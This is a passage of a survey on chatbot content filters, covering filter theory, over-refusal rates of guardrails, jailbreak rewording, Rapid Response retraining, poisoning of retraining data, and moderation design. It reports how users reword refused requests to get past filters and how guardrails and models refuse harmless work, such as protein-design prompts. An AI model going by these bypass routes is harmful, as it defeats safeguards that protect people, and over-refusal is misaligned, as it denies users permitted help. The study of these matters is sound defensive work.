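Milli and colleagues illustrate the first case with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the threshold for a loan widened the gap. Milli and colleagues used real scores but assumed how hard it is to raise them. Comparable evidence for chatbots would require data on different groups' original requests and on how much effort each group puts into rewording them. Making rewording easier for the disadvantaged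 group may not help, since Milli and colleagues cite concurrent work in which such a subsidy can leave everyone worse off.

### A model in which moderation reduces distortion

Social burden treats a filter as the reason people depart from what they meant to say. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, study social media, where people may depart from it anyway to follow a harmful trend. A user who originally meant to post x, and publishes z instead, receives

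u(z) = [1 if z passes, 0 if not] × (z·e) − c|z − x|²,

where e is the direction of the trend, z·e measures how well the post fits it, and c is the user's cost of change. Without moderation, the best choice is x + e/(2c), because moving with the trend brings a steady gain while the cost rises with the square of the distance.

The filter allows posts on one side of a boundary, and the allowed region must be convex. The user's best response then takes one of three forms. In the examples, posts lie on a line where higher numbers are more harmful, and the boundary is at 0.6. We set c = 2.5, so every user would like to move their post up by 0.2.

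1. If the preferred post passes, the user publishes it. Someone who starts at 0.30 posts 0.50.
2. If the original would pass but the preferred post would not, the user publishes the point on the boundary nearest to the preferred post. Someone who starts at 0.50 would like to post 0.70 but posts 0.60.
3. If neither would pass, the user either retreats to the boundary or leaves the post unchanged and loses it. Someone at 0.65 retreats to 0.60. Someone at 1.20 would pay 0.90 to retreat and gain only 0.60, so the filter removes the post.

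Ahmadi and colleagues define social distortion as the squared distance between the original post and the published one, counted only for users whose originals would pass. They exclude moves away from the harmful side because they regard them as improvements. Moderation reduces the distortion of the user at 0.50 from 0.04 to 0.01, and under this definition it can never increase anyone's distortion.

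The boundary reduces distortion most for users who start on it or just inside it. The reduction is 0.04 for a user who starts exactly on the boundary, 0.03 for one who starts 0.1 short of it, and zero for one who starts 0.2 short. Distortion therefore falls most when the boundary runs through a dense cluster of posts, because it holds back many people who would otherwise follow the trend.

The same boundary also restricts many people. The free-speech constraint limits the share of users whose preferred posts the filter would block. That share includes a user who posts 0.60 instead of 0.70, even though the 0.60 post stays up. Ahmadi and colleagues illustrate the conflict between protecting speech and reducing distortion with posts spread evenly over a disc. As the boundary moves across the disc in the direction of the trend, the share of posts that remain rises steadily, while the reduction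 in distortion rises and then falls.

A chatbot operator should usually reverse the advice about dense content and put the boundary where harmless requests are sparse, to reduce the burden on users. Without a filter, a user would type the original request, so a filter can only add distortion. In the one-score example, a cluster of harmless requests just below the threshold means that many people have to reword. But the social media model might fit users who copy a popular jailbreak prompt hoping for a fuller answer to an innocent question, since a filter that blocks the prompt would push them back towards plain wording.

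#### Finding the best filter

The operator must estimate distortion from a sample of posts. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the sample needed for a linear filter grows at most with the square of the number of features, apart from logarithmic terms, and with 1/ε². Here ε is the permitted error in both the distortion and the share of posts filtered. Going from five features to the 768 numbers of a typical text embedding would multiply the main term of this bound by about 24,000. If a filter combines several linear rules, the bound grows much faster still with the number of rules.

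Even with enough data, finding the best linear filter under the free-speech limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The hard part is finding a boundary that passes close to as many posts as possible without blocking too many. The proof starts from a known hard problem about covering a set exactly with groups of three.

Ahmadi and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a penalty that grows the further users' preferred posts lie beyond the boundary. The method minimises the distortion term plus λ times this penalty. A larger λ protects more speech but reduces distortion less, so the operator can find a suitable value by repeated halving. For each λ, the method smooths the objective and improves the filter in small steps. The printed formula for these steps also gives credit for some posts that start just over the boundary, which the original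 definition leaves out, so the method as printed solves a slightly different problem.

The experiment used 500 simulated users with five features, grouped in five clusters, and was repeated on 20 datasets. As the penalty weight λ rose from 0.1 to 100, the boundary moved towards the edge of the population and more posts stayed up. The reduction in distortion rose at first and then fell. The initial rise would not occur with exact solutions, because lowering λ can't make the best achievable reduction smaller, so the method presumably missed the best filters when λ was small.

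The method learns offline from unaltered posts, and it needs to know how burdensome it is for each user to change a post. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest obtaining clean examples by deleting the parts of posts that break the rules. A chatbot's operator can't recover an original request this way, because the user may already have reworded the offending part. The operator could still measure distortion separately from mistakes and limit how many people the filter may affect, though the hardness result suggests that such a limit can make even a simple filter difficult to optimise.

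### Removing posts and rewriting them

In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) used 5 million US political tweets to measure how moderation changes real discussion. They represented each tweet as an embedding, so that tweets with similar meanings lay close together, and compared the mean and spread of the embeddings before and after removing tweets that an automated tool had rated as toxic.

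Habibi and colleagues found that removing tweets with a toxicity score above 0.8 deleted 3 per cent of their sample and shifted its content about as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random, which removed twice as many tweets. Removing 3 per cent of tweets at random had no effect. About 96 per cent of the shift came from a narrower spread of content, because moderation removed unusual tweets. Insults against politicians were the most affected topic, but moderation also strongly affected discussions of racism and the Black Lives Matter movement. A substantial shift remained after the researchers removed the part of each tweet's embedding associated with toxicity, so the loss was not limited to rude language.

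GPT-4o mini, a language model, rewrote every tweet that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and replacing the tweets changed the discussion less than removing them. The benefit was smallest in topics where toxic words were central to the discussion.

Removing a post is like a harmless chatbot user giving up after a refusal, and rewriting it is like that user rewording the request and getting through. The comparison suggests that rewording preserves more than refusal does. But the study didn't examine how users would react, and software did the rewriting. Nobody asked the original writers whether the new versions still expressed what they meant. The average similarity between originals and rewrites was 0.97, where 1 means identical direction in the embedding space, yet one rewrite turned a slur against Jews into a remark about having strong feelings on the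 topic. The new version is more civil, but it shows that high average similarity is compatible with a large change in meaning.

### How often guardrails block harmless prompts

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared 22 guardrail configurations and concluded that stronger protection usually reduces usability. All five researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products tested. They report F1 scores rather than the share of prompts blocked. An F1 score combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

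Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.971 for allowing prompts on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. If every prompt in the set is harmless, an F1 score of F means that the guardrail blocked a share (2 − 2F)/(2 − F) of them, which is 5.6 per cent for Llama Guard. On the same assumption, Gemini 2.0 Flash, used as a guardrail with a simple instruction, blocked about 7 per cent, but 30 per cent when told to reason step by step. Microsoft's Azure filter blocked none of the PHTest prompts, but it scored only 0.010 on one of the sets of harmful prompts.

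Several papers report the shares directly. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails (2026)* uses clinical questions, and *HE-Guardrail (2026)* uses a mixture of ordinary and harmful-looking prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails (2026)* and *PGuard (2026)* introduce guardrails and test them on XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming words. *PGuard* also uses real traffic and OR-Bench, a much larger set built for the same purpose as XSTest.

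| Guardrail | Harmless prompts | Share blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 1,000 clinical questions | 0.2% | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | the same questions | 3.8% | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* |
| ShieldGemma 2B | the same questions | 5.3% | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | the same questions | 7.4% | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* |
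| Llama Guard | 805 from AlpacaEval | 1.4% | *HE-Guardrail* |
| Llama Guard | 1,000 from OR-Bench | 2.2% | *HE-Guardrail* |
| Arbiter | XSTest | 4.8% | *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* |
| PGuard, one version | average of XSTest and OR-Bench | 6.1% | *PGuard* |
| SIREN | average of XSTest and OR-Bench | 22.4% | *PGuard* |
| PGuard, several versions | real harmless text traffic | 3.7% to 5.1% | *PGuard* |

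A guardrail that blocks few harmless requests may simply be lenient. OpenAI's filter blocked almost no clinical questions, but it caught only 46 per cent of 1,100 harmful medical queries, while Llama Guard 3 caught 98.6 per cent. A guardrail's strictness on one test also does not predict its strictness on another. In a comparison of 18 guardrails, *TRACE (2026)* reports that the older LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma models blocked safe content far more often than they missed harmful content.

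An average can also hide a heavy burden on one profession. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 language models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. Two thirds of the prompts involved dangerous pathogens or toxins, so not every refusal was wrong. But Claude Opus 4.7 was 65 per cent worse than earlier versions at telling benign prompts from dangerous ones. It had become stricter with harmless biologists without getting better at detecting dangerous prompts. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models fell under the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of standard refusal templates rather than case-by-case reasoning.

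These benchmarks send fixed prompts, so their figures show how often a harmless request fails as first worded. They don't measure social burden, because they leave out how many users later get through and how much effort rewording takes. In the one-score example, a threshold of 0.70 blocks 40 per cent of harmless requests in their original wording, but every harmless user eventually gets an answer. The filter would look terrible on a benchmark but perfect in a count of mistakes after rewording.

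### Correction or distortion

Whether the 40 per cent matters depends on what happens to a request when a user rewords it. One view is that rewording corrects the filter's errors with little loss to the user. XSTest includes requests that use "kill" for ending a computer process, and a programmer can write "stop" instead and get the same answer. The nurse who adds that she treats overdoses may get a better answer than her first wording would have, because the chatbot can then fit its answer to her work. If 5 per cent of harmless users have to reword and each loses 5 per cent of the value of an answer, the social burden is 0.0025. An operator could reasonably accept that burden to keep out people who want to poison someone.

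Users may get past a strict filter by asking for something other than what they wanted. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took 265 requests that chatbots had refused, all for something usable such as instructions, code or text to send. When these were rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic, 263 were no longer refused. If a service's users rephrased their requests this way, its log would show successes, even though a user who wanted a working script had received only an explanation. The models in this test had no separate filter, but the same thing could happen with one. The operator would be unlikely to notice, because the log contains only the questions users settled for.

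The standard theory can represent both cases, since the loss from rephrasing includes getting a less useful answer. The programmer loses almost nothing, while the person who wanted a script may lose almost the whole value of an answer. The theory assumes that users consider this loss when deciding whether to rephrase. But they may discover it only after reading the answer, so choosing to rephrase doesn't prove that the loss was small.

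Rewording looks most like correction when a filter reacts to a word or lacks a fact that the user can supply, and most like distortion when the filter blocks the kind of help requested. Jordan's results suggest that the second situation explains many of the refusals that chatbots still give. None of these studies compares what people first wanted to ask with the answer they finally got, so it is unknown which kind of rewording is more common among harmless users.

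## Design choices for updating a chatbot's filter

A deployed chatbot can refuse a request at several points, and refusals at each point leave the operator a different record to learn from. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such system, introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. Classifiers check the request and the model's answer in real time, and the model itself may also decline. Slower classifiers later search stored conversations for harmful exchanges that got through, and their findings help improve the real-time classifiers. The system covers a narrow range of dangerous content, at first only biological weapons, but a general content filter could have the same stages.

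### Filtering the answer as well as the request

Nearly all the theory concerns filters that judge what the user writes. An output filter judges what the model writes, which the user controls only indirectly. When a chatbot has both, a harmful user needs a wording that passes the input filter and gets the model to give a useful answer that looks harmless to the output filter. This should make successful rephrasing harder, because hiding the content of an answer tends to make it less useful.

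Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains some of the few measurements of how much time and detail people lose when they work around a filter. In a public challenge, people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four managed all eight, and those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average. The answers that passed Anthropic's marking scheme were also less detailed, scoring about 69 per cent of an unrestricted model's score across the eight questions. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, which probably explains part of the gap. The figures are for the system as a whole, so they don't show how much the output filter adds.

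The operator should record which layer refused each request. If the model refuses a harmful request that the input filter allowed, nobody is harmed, but the input filter still made a mistake. A slightly different wording may get past the model too. When the input filter blocks a request, the model never produces an answer, so the operator can't learn whether the output filter would have blocked one.

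### What the operator doesn't learn from a refusal

Most of the mistake bounds in earlier sections assume that the operator learns the true label of every request, including blocked ones. After blocking a harmless request, the strategic perceptron corrects its weights and the biased vote removes candidates. The slow learner that Shao and colleagues designed for hidden filters also needs to know about wrongly blocked requests. On a real service, the operator may later discover a harmful request that got through, but a harmless request that the filter blocks looks like any other refusal.

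This is one-sided feedback, also called apple tasting, because you can only find out whether an apple is good by biting it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) uses a definition in which a learner that predicts 0 for an input receives no feedback on it. A class of rules still counts as learnable if some method's mistakes grow more slowly than the number of inputs.

In the one-score example, one-sided feedback makes a strict filter look better than it is. At a threshold of 0.60, the filter lets through harmful requests that make up 10 per cent of all requests, and the operator can discover these mistakes. At 0.80, the filter also misjudges 10 per cent of requests, but all of them are harmless requests it refuses, so the operator sees no mistakes. The earlier rule that moves the threshold by comparing the two kinds of mistake would never lower it.

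#### One-sided feedback with users who reword

*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies one-sided feedback when users also reword their inputs. Its examples are lending and hiring. In lending, the feedback is one-sided because a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Under the standard model of users, the two problems make each other worse.

| Score of the submitted request | Is it the original? | Does the operator learn the label? |
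|---|---|---|
| below the threshold | yes | no |
| exactly at the threshold | perhaps not | yes |
| above the threshold | yes | yes |

Balcan and Beyhaghi's method learns from blocked requests because users haven't reworded them. Without review, those are the requests whose labels are missing.

The main algorithm from Harris and colleagues learns only from requests in the last row. It assumes that the benefit of answering depends linearly on the features of the original request, plus random noise, and that a refusal has a fixed, known value. With d features, it runs like this:

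1. Allow the first d requests, whatever they are, so that nobody has a reason to reword.
2. Use them to estimate how the benefit of answering depends on the features.
3. Allow later requests only if their estimated benefit clears a threshold, which the operator raises to allow for the rephrasing budget.
4. Update the estimate only from requests strictly above the threshold.

If the operator also used requests at the threshold, the estimate could remain wrong however much data it collected.

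Harris and colleagues measure "strategic regret", which compares the operator with the best filter for users who never reword. This standard is at least as demanding as Stackelberg regret. If users arrive at random from a varied enough population, the regret after T users is of order √T, but the constant factor can grow exponentially with the number of features.

The constant is large because few requests score far enough above the threshold. Suppose original requests are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, the unraised boundary passes through its centre, and the budget is 0.2. If each request is described by 10 features, the operator can learn from about 28 per cent of requests. With 100 features, the share falls to about 2 per cent, and with the 768 numbers of a typical text embedding, it falls to one request in 90 million. In this population, every sequence of such filters yields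 the same number of usable requests on average, so choosing the filters more cleverly doesn't help. Real embeddings aren't spread evenly, so their share could be very different.

The other methods avoid this constant but have their own weaknesses. An operator can allow everything for a fixed period and then settle on one filter, which gives a regret of order d·T^(2/3). With 100 features and a million users, that comes to a million, or one unit of benefit per user, so the guarantee is very weak. If an opponent chooses the users, the bound becomes T^((d+1)/(d+2)). With 100 features, halving the average regret per user would take about 5 × 10³⁰ times as many users.

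The main algorithm suits text better than the strategic perceptron in two ways. It can be adapted to users who overshoot the threshold by a limited amount, which they will do when no wording scores exactly at the threshold. It also learns the right weights even if the operator overestimates the rephrasing budget, though more slowly and with extra regret.

### Reviewing refusals and hearing appeals

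A chatbot's operator can have a reviewer read and label a blocked request without anyone answering it. A bank lacks this option because it can find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid only by lending the money.

Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests a day and reviewers read 100 of them, chosen at random. If five are harmless, the operator can estimate that 5 per cent of refusals are wrong, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 1,900 reviews. The operator may review requests near the threshold more often, because they are more useful for deciding where the threshold should be. But the operator must then weight each reviewed request by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in Hutton and colleagues' method for requests whose originals the operator seldom sees.

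Random review preserves some of the earlier guarantees but allows more mistakes. The strategic perceptron's proof limits the number of corrections, so it still holds if the operator leaves some mistakes uncorrected. If the operator discovers only 1 per cent of mistakes, there is one correction for every 100 mistakes on average, and the limit of 144 mistakes in the earlier example becomes an average of up to 14,400. The total will be lower if the operator always discovers harmful requests that get through.

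Reviewers also have to judge a user's purpose from the wording of the request. If a nurse and a poisoner send the same question, reviewers can use random sampling to measure how often the filter blocks it, but not to determine how often the filter should block it.

An appeal can supply the missing context, but the people who appeal aren't a random sample. If 10 per cent of blocked requests are harmless, and 20 per cent of harmless users appeal but only 5 per cent of harmful ones do, harmless users would make 31 per cent of appeals. An operator who relied on appeals alone would then think wrongful blocks were three times as common as they are. People who can easily find another wording have little reason to appeal, so appeals should come mostly from people for whom no wording works. Random review can show how many others gave up. None of the theorems covers appeals. Anthropic plans to collect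 users' feedback on wrongly blocked content and use it to refine the classifiers.

Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifier actions after checking their legitimacy and security, and continues to monitor their use. Because these users don't face the full filter, they have less reason to reword their requests. The operator could therefore see harmless requests in their original wording on subjects the filter usually blocks, which it rarely gets from other users. These requests would still be a poor guide to how a student or a hobbyist asks about the same subject.

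### Responding to a failure after it happens

When a harmful request gets through, the operator can correct the filter for that text or for a whole family of similar texts. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested the second approach. It starts from the assumption that no filter will stop every jailbreak, a wording that gets a model to answer what it should refuse, so the operator should learn quickly from the ones that succeed. In their strongest version, the operator proceeds as follows:

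1. Detect a successful jailbreak after the model has answered.
2. Have a language model write many variants in the same style, each with a different harmful aim.
3. Retrain the input filter on these variants and on harmless requests from real conversations.
4. Set the threshold so that the filter refuses about as many requests as before.

Peng and colleagues tested Llama Guard 2 as the filter for three chatbots against six families of jailbreak. For each family, they also prepared an altered version and left it out of the filter's training. They used different harmful aims for training and testing, so the filter could not succeed by memorising topics. After the filter had been given one example from each family, the success rate fell by 99.6 per cent for new jailbreaks of the same kind and by 93.6 per cent for the altered versions.

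The generated variants accounted for much of this improvement. After retraining on the observed examples alone, jailbreaks had an average success rate of 12 per cent across both kinds of test. Adding up to 1,000 variants per family reduced it to about 1.3 per cent. Filters based on text patterns also did well on jailbreaks of the same kind, but they lost more of their advantage on the altered ones.

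In the theory, the operator tries to infer the original request from a reworded one. The strategic perceptron, for example, replaces the reworded request with a surrogate closer to what the original may have been. Rapid Response instead takes one disguised request and generates others that use the same disguise. This may suit text better because it needs neither a measure of distance between requests nor a list of all possible rewordings, but it relies on a language model to produce the rewordings that people will try next.

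Peng and colleagues tested the retrained filters on fixed sets of jailbreaks, so no attacker was adapting to the new filter. The altered versions show what happens when someone tries a similar disguise, but a real attacker can keep trying. If half of all attempts with an altered version worked before retraining, a fall of 93.6 per cent would mean that 3.2 per cent still worked. Someone who made 20 independent attempts would then have a 48 per cent chance of at least one success. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know the method may be able to exploit it.

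The retrained filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. But those requests came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from which software had removed inappropriate content. The software may also have removed harmless requests that look harmful, the kind a stricter filter is most likely to block. Peng and colleagues add that retraining on WildChat probably helped the filter fit that collection, so the result may not carry over to another service's users.

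#### How Anthropic uses it

Anthropic's 2025 report on activating the safeguards lists Rapid Response as one of its methods. Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. According to the report, adjusting the classifiers can often be done in 1 to 10 days, while new kinds of defence take weeks or months. Anthropic finds jailbreaks through later monitoring, firms that watch public forums and black markets, and rewards of up to $26,000 for people who report them.

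Fixing failures after they happen works only if the first few do limited damage. Anthropic argues that this is true of the misuse it worries about most, because someone with only basic training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a weapon. A fix within ten days could interrupt such a project. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a little help is enough. The operator of a general content filter would have to judge separately for each kind of harm whether the first few failures would do limited damage.

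Anthropic describes its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate content that the classifiers wrongly flag, in relative terms. It said in 2025 that it had cut false positives significantly between research and production, and that it expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It also set a lower false-positive target for the release versions than for the version used in the public challenge, and warned that this might make the deployed system easier to get past. The 50-hour figure may therefore overstate the effort needed to get past the deployed version. In 2026, introducing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described its methods for blocking dangerous content as "increasingly sophisticated and accurate". These statements cannot be compared with the refusal rates in the previous section.

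### Checking the data before retraining

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can corrupt this kind of retraining pipeline through the inputs it learns from. The theory offers little protection because most of its guarantees let an opponent choose the requests but assume that every label is correct. As shown earlier, a single label that no good filter would assign can make the strategic perceptron fail.

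An operator can check each new filter before release on test sets kept out of the pipeline. One set should contain harmless requests, another should contain the jailbreaks that earlier updates were meant to stop, and a third should contain new examples of the latest jailbreak. Good results on the third set alone would not show whether the update had made the filter worse on the other two.

The set of harmless test requests needs enough examples in each subject, because a filter can refuse nearly everything in one subject and still have a low overall refusal rate. If a filter allows all of 300 randomly chosen harmless requests about biology, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that it blocks fewer than 1 per cent of such requests. With 30 requests, the same result would show only that it blocks fewer than about 10 per cent.

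The more often an operator updates a filter, the more likely it is that a faulty version will eventually pass testing. An operator who retrains every ten days tests about 36 filters a year. If a faulty filter has a 5 per cent chance of passing and all 36 are faulty, the chance that at least one passes is 84 per cent. A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because engineers choose among filters by their results on it and gradually fit the filter to it. The operator therefore needs to add fresh examples periodically.

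Held-back tests can't show how users will respond to the new filter. The operator could first deploy it to a small random group of users and have reviewers read a sample of what the group submits. That trial would still miss rewordings that take longer to spread.

People can also review new training data before the filter learns from it. They can check that the labels are right, that generated variants are examples of the problem, and that no single account or source supplies too much of the data. This review slows the response to a real jailbreak, but in the model of users who plan ahead, the delay also reduces what anyone can gain by misleading the filter. The operator could block the exact text of a dangerous jailbreak at once and take longer over the broader retraining.

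Reviewers can examine only what the service has kept. Anthropic's 2025 report on activating the safeguards says that privacy and data retention limits constrain its later monitoring. In a 2026 update to its scaling policy, Anthropic said it had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Keeping conversations longer would help an operator trace an old jailbreak or correct an old label, but it would also require storing more private conversations from harmless users.

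### Judging a message, a conversation or an account

In the standard model, each user sends one request, and the filter judges it alone. Real users send many messages, and *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Brown and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much a filter can miss when it ignores a user's other messages. The study covers about 2 million chat messages from 105,214 users in four games on the Roblox gaming platform. Roblox had masked some or all of the text in 88,273 of these messages, or 4.3 per cent.

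A small number of users accounted for most of the filtered messages. Kaushik and colleagues then read 12,612 messages to see what 94 users did after the filter acted on their messages. They found that users kept rewording and refining their attempts. In strategic classification, by contrast, a user knows the filter and either sends one successful rewording or gives up.

The 94 users don't show how many filtered users persist, because the sample focused on people with at least seven filtered messages. Many filtered messages also don't prove that a user is harmful, since a filter can repeatedly flag the same harmless habit by mistake. A chatbot's operator has a better chance of recognising a disguised message than Roblox does, because the user needs the chatbot itself to understand it. Roblox players write to other people, who may understand a message that software can't.

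Kaushik and colleagues recommend judging conversations instead of isolated messages. For a chatbot, this could also recover some of the evidence that the theory lacks, because a refused first message may be the original version of a later request. But judging more messages together doesn't guarantee accuracy. They used a language model to look for unsafe chats in blocks of 50 messages. When they compared its results with human labels, only 31 per cent of its warnings were right, and it missed 29 per cent of the unsafe material. A model like this could help choose what people should review, but it would make far too many mistakes to block conversations automatically.

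Checking every conversation closely would take too much computing power on a service with millions of users. Kaushik and colleagues therefore suggest using a slower, more capable model, possibly with human help, for users whose messages the filter has acted on more than a set number of times. They also propose sharing this information between games. A small share of accounts sends most of the filtered messages, so an operator could cover most of those messages by watching only these accounts.

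Counting refusals would also flag some harmless users. Suppose seven refusals in a month trigger closer checks. Someone who sends 200 harmless requests in that month to a filter that wrongly blocks 2 per cent of them has about a one in nine chance of reaching seven. If the filter wrongly blocks 10 per cent of requests in that person's profession, reaching seven is almost certain. Using the share of requests refused instead of the count would help heavy users but not people in that profession, so reviewers should check a sample of the refusals before the account faces any penalty.

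Penalizing the whole account for refused requests also affects whether users try new wordings. Suppose an answer is worth 1 to a user, and each new wording takes effort worth 0.05 and has a 10 per cent chance of passing. Another try brings an average gain of 0.05. If every refusal also reduces the value of the account by 0.1, another try brings an average loss of 0.04, and a user who weighs the odds stops. The penalty deters harmless users in the same position just as much, but not anyone who can open a new account for free. Closer checks without a penalty would be milder, though users who knew about them might still hesitate to try again.

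### Blocking, flagging or rewriting

An operator who finds a harmful answer can withhold it, add a warning or change its content. Kominers and Shapiro (2026), in *Robust Content Moderation*, compare such choices in a model with a sender, a moderator and a receiver. In a chatbot, these are the language model, the filter and the user. The moderator can block, flag or modify what the sender transmits, but can't control what the receiver does with it.

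Kominers and Shapiro call a policy robustly effective if the receiver can't restore the original outcome by interpreting the moderated messages differently. They show that such a policy must remove information. If the receiver can reconstruct the unmoderated message, or an equally informative one, from what the moderator lets through, the policy may change nothing.

For example, suppose a harmful project depends on one detail that has four equally likely values, and the chatbot knows the right one.

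| What the filter does | User's chance of getting the detail right |
|---|---|
| nothing | 100% |
| adds a warning | 100% |
| rewrites the answer in milder language | 100% |
| blocks the answer only when the detail has the third value | 100% |
| always leaves the detail out | 25% |

In the fourth row, a user who knows the policy can work out the dangerous detail from the refusal, so the operator should not let refusals depend on whether that detail is correct.

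Removing information also harms people who would have used it well. In one of Kominers and Shapiro's examples, the knowledge needed to build a bomb can also help someone make fertiliser, so any policy that stops all bomb-making also stops some people from making fertiliser. Exemptions for vetted users can reduce this loss, but only for people who can pass the vetting.

When senders can reword a message, the moderator has to remove the information from every form it could take, including disguised ones. Kominers and Shapiro point out that language models make this harder because they can easily encode and decode text. A developer may be able to make moderation easier by trying to keep the information out of the model's training data, but in practice this is difficult and can make the model's answers worse. Even a filter that covers every wording can't stop users from finding the information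 on another service.

Flags work better when the user trusts the operator and both want to avoid the same harm. Someone who asks about combining two medicines may welcome a warning because they want the filter to decide correctly, while someone who wants to poison a relative only wants to pass the filter and will ignore it. Kominers and Shapiro also examined the policies of 13 social media platforms. Rules that remove information, such as bans on posting personal details, tended to appear early and remain in place. Fact-checking labels came later, and X and Meta have ended or cut back their use of outside fact-checkers. That fits the theory, but fact-checking is also expensive and politically contested, which may also explain this pattern.

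A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details may combine some of the advantages of blocking and answering. Suppose the chatbot in the one-score example, with its threshold of 0.70, gives a partial answer to every request below the threshold, and harmless users value this answer at 0.6. The user at 0.55 accepts the partial answer, because the full answer would be worth only 0.25 after subtracting the effort of rewording. Only harmless users within 0.08 of the threshold still gain by rewording, so the log contains more original requests, and harmless users who don't reword still get some help. The benefit depends on the missing details being the ones a harmful user needs. If a harmful user can assemble those details from several partial answers, the filter hasn't removed the information, and the operator will have to judge the answers together.
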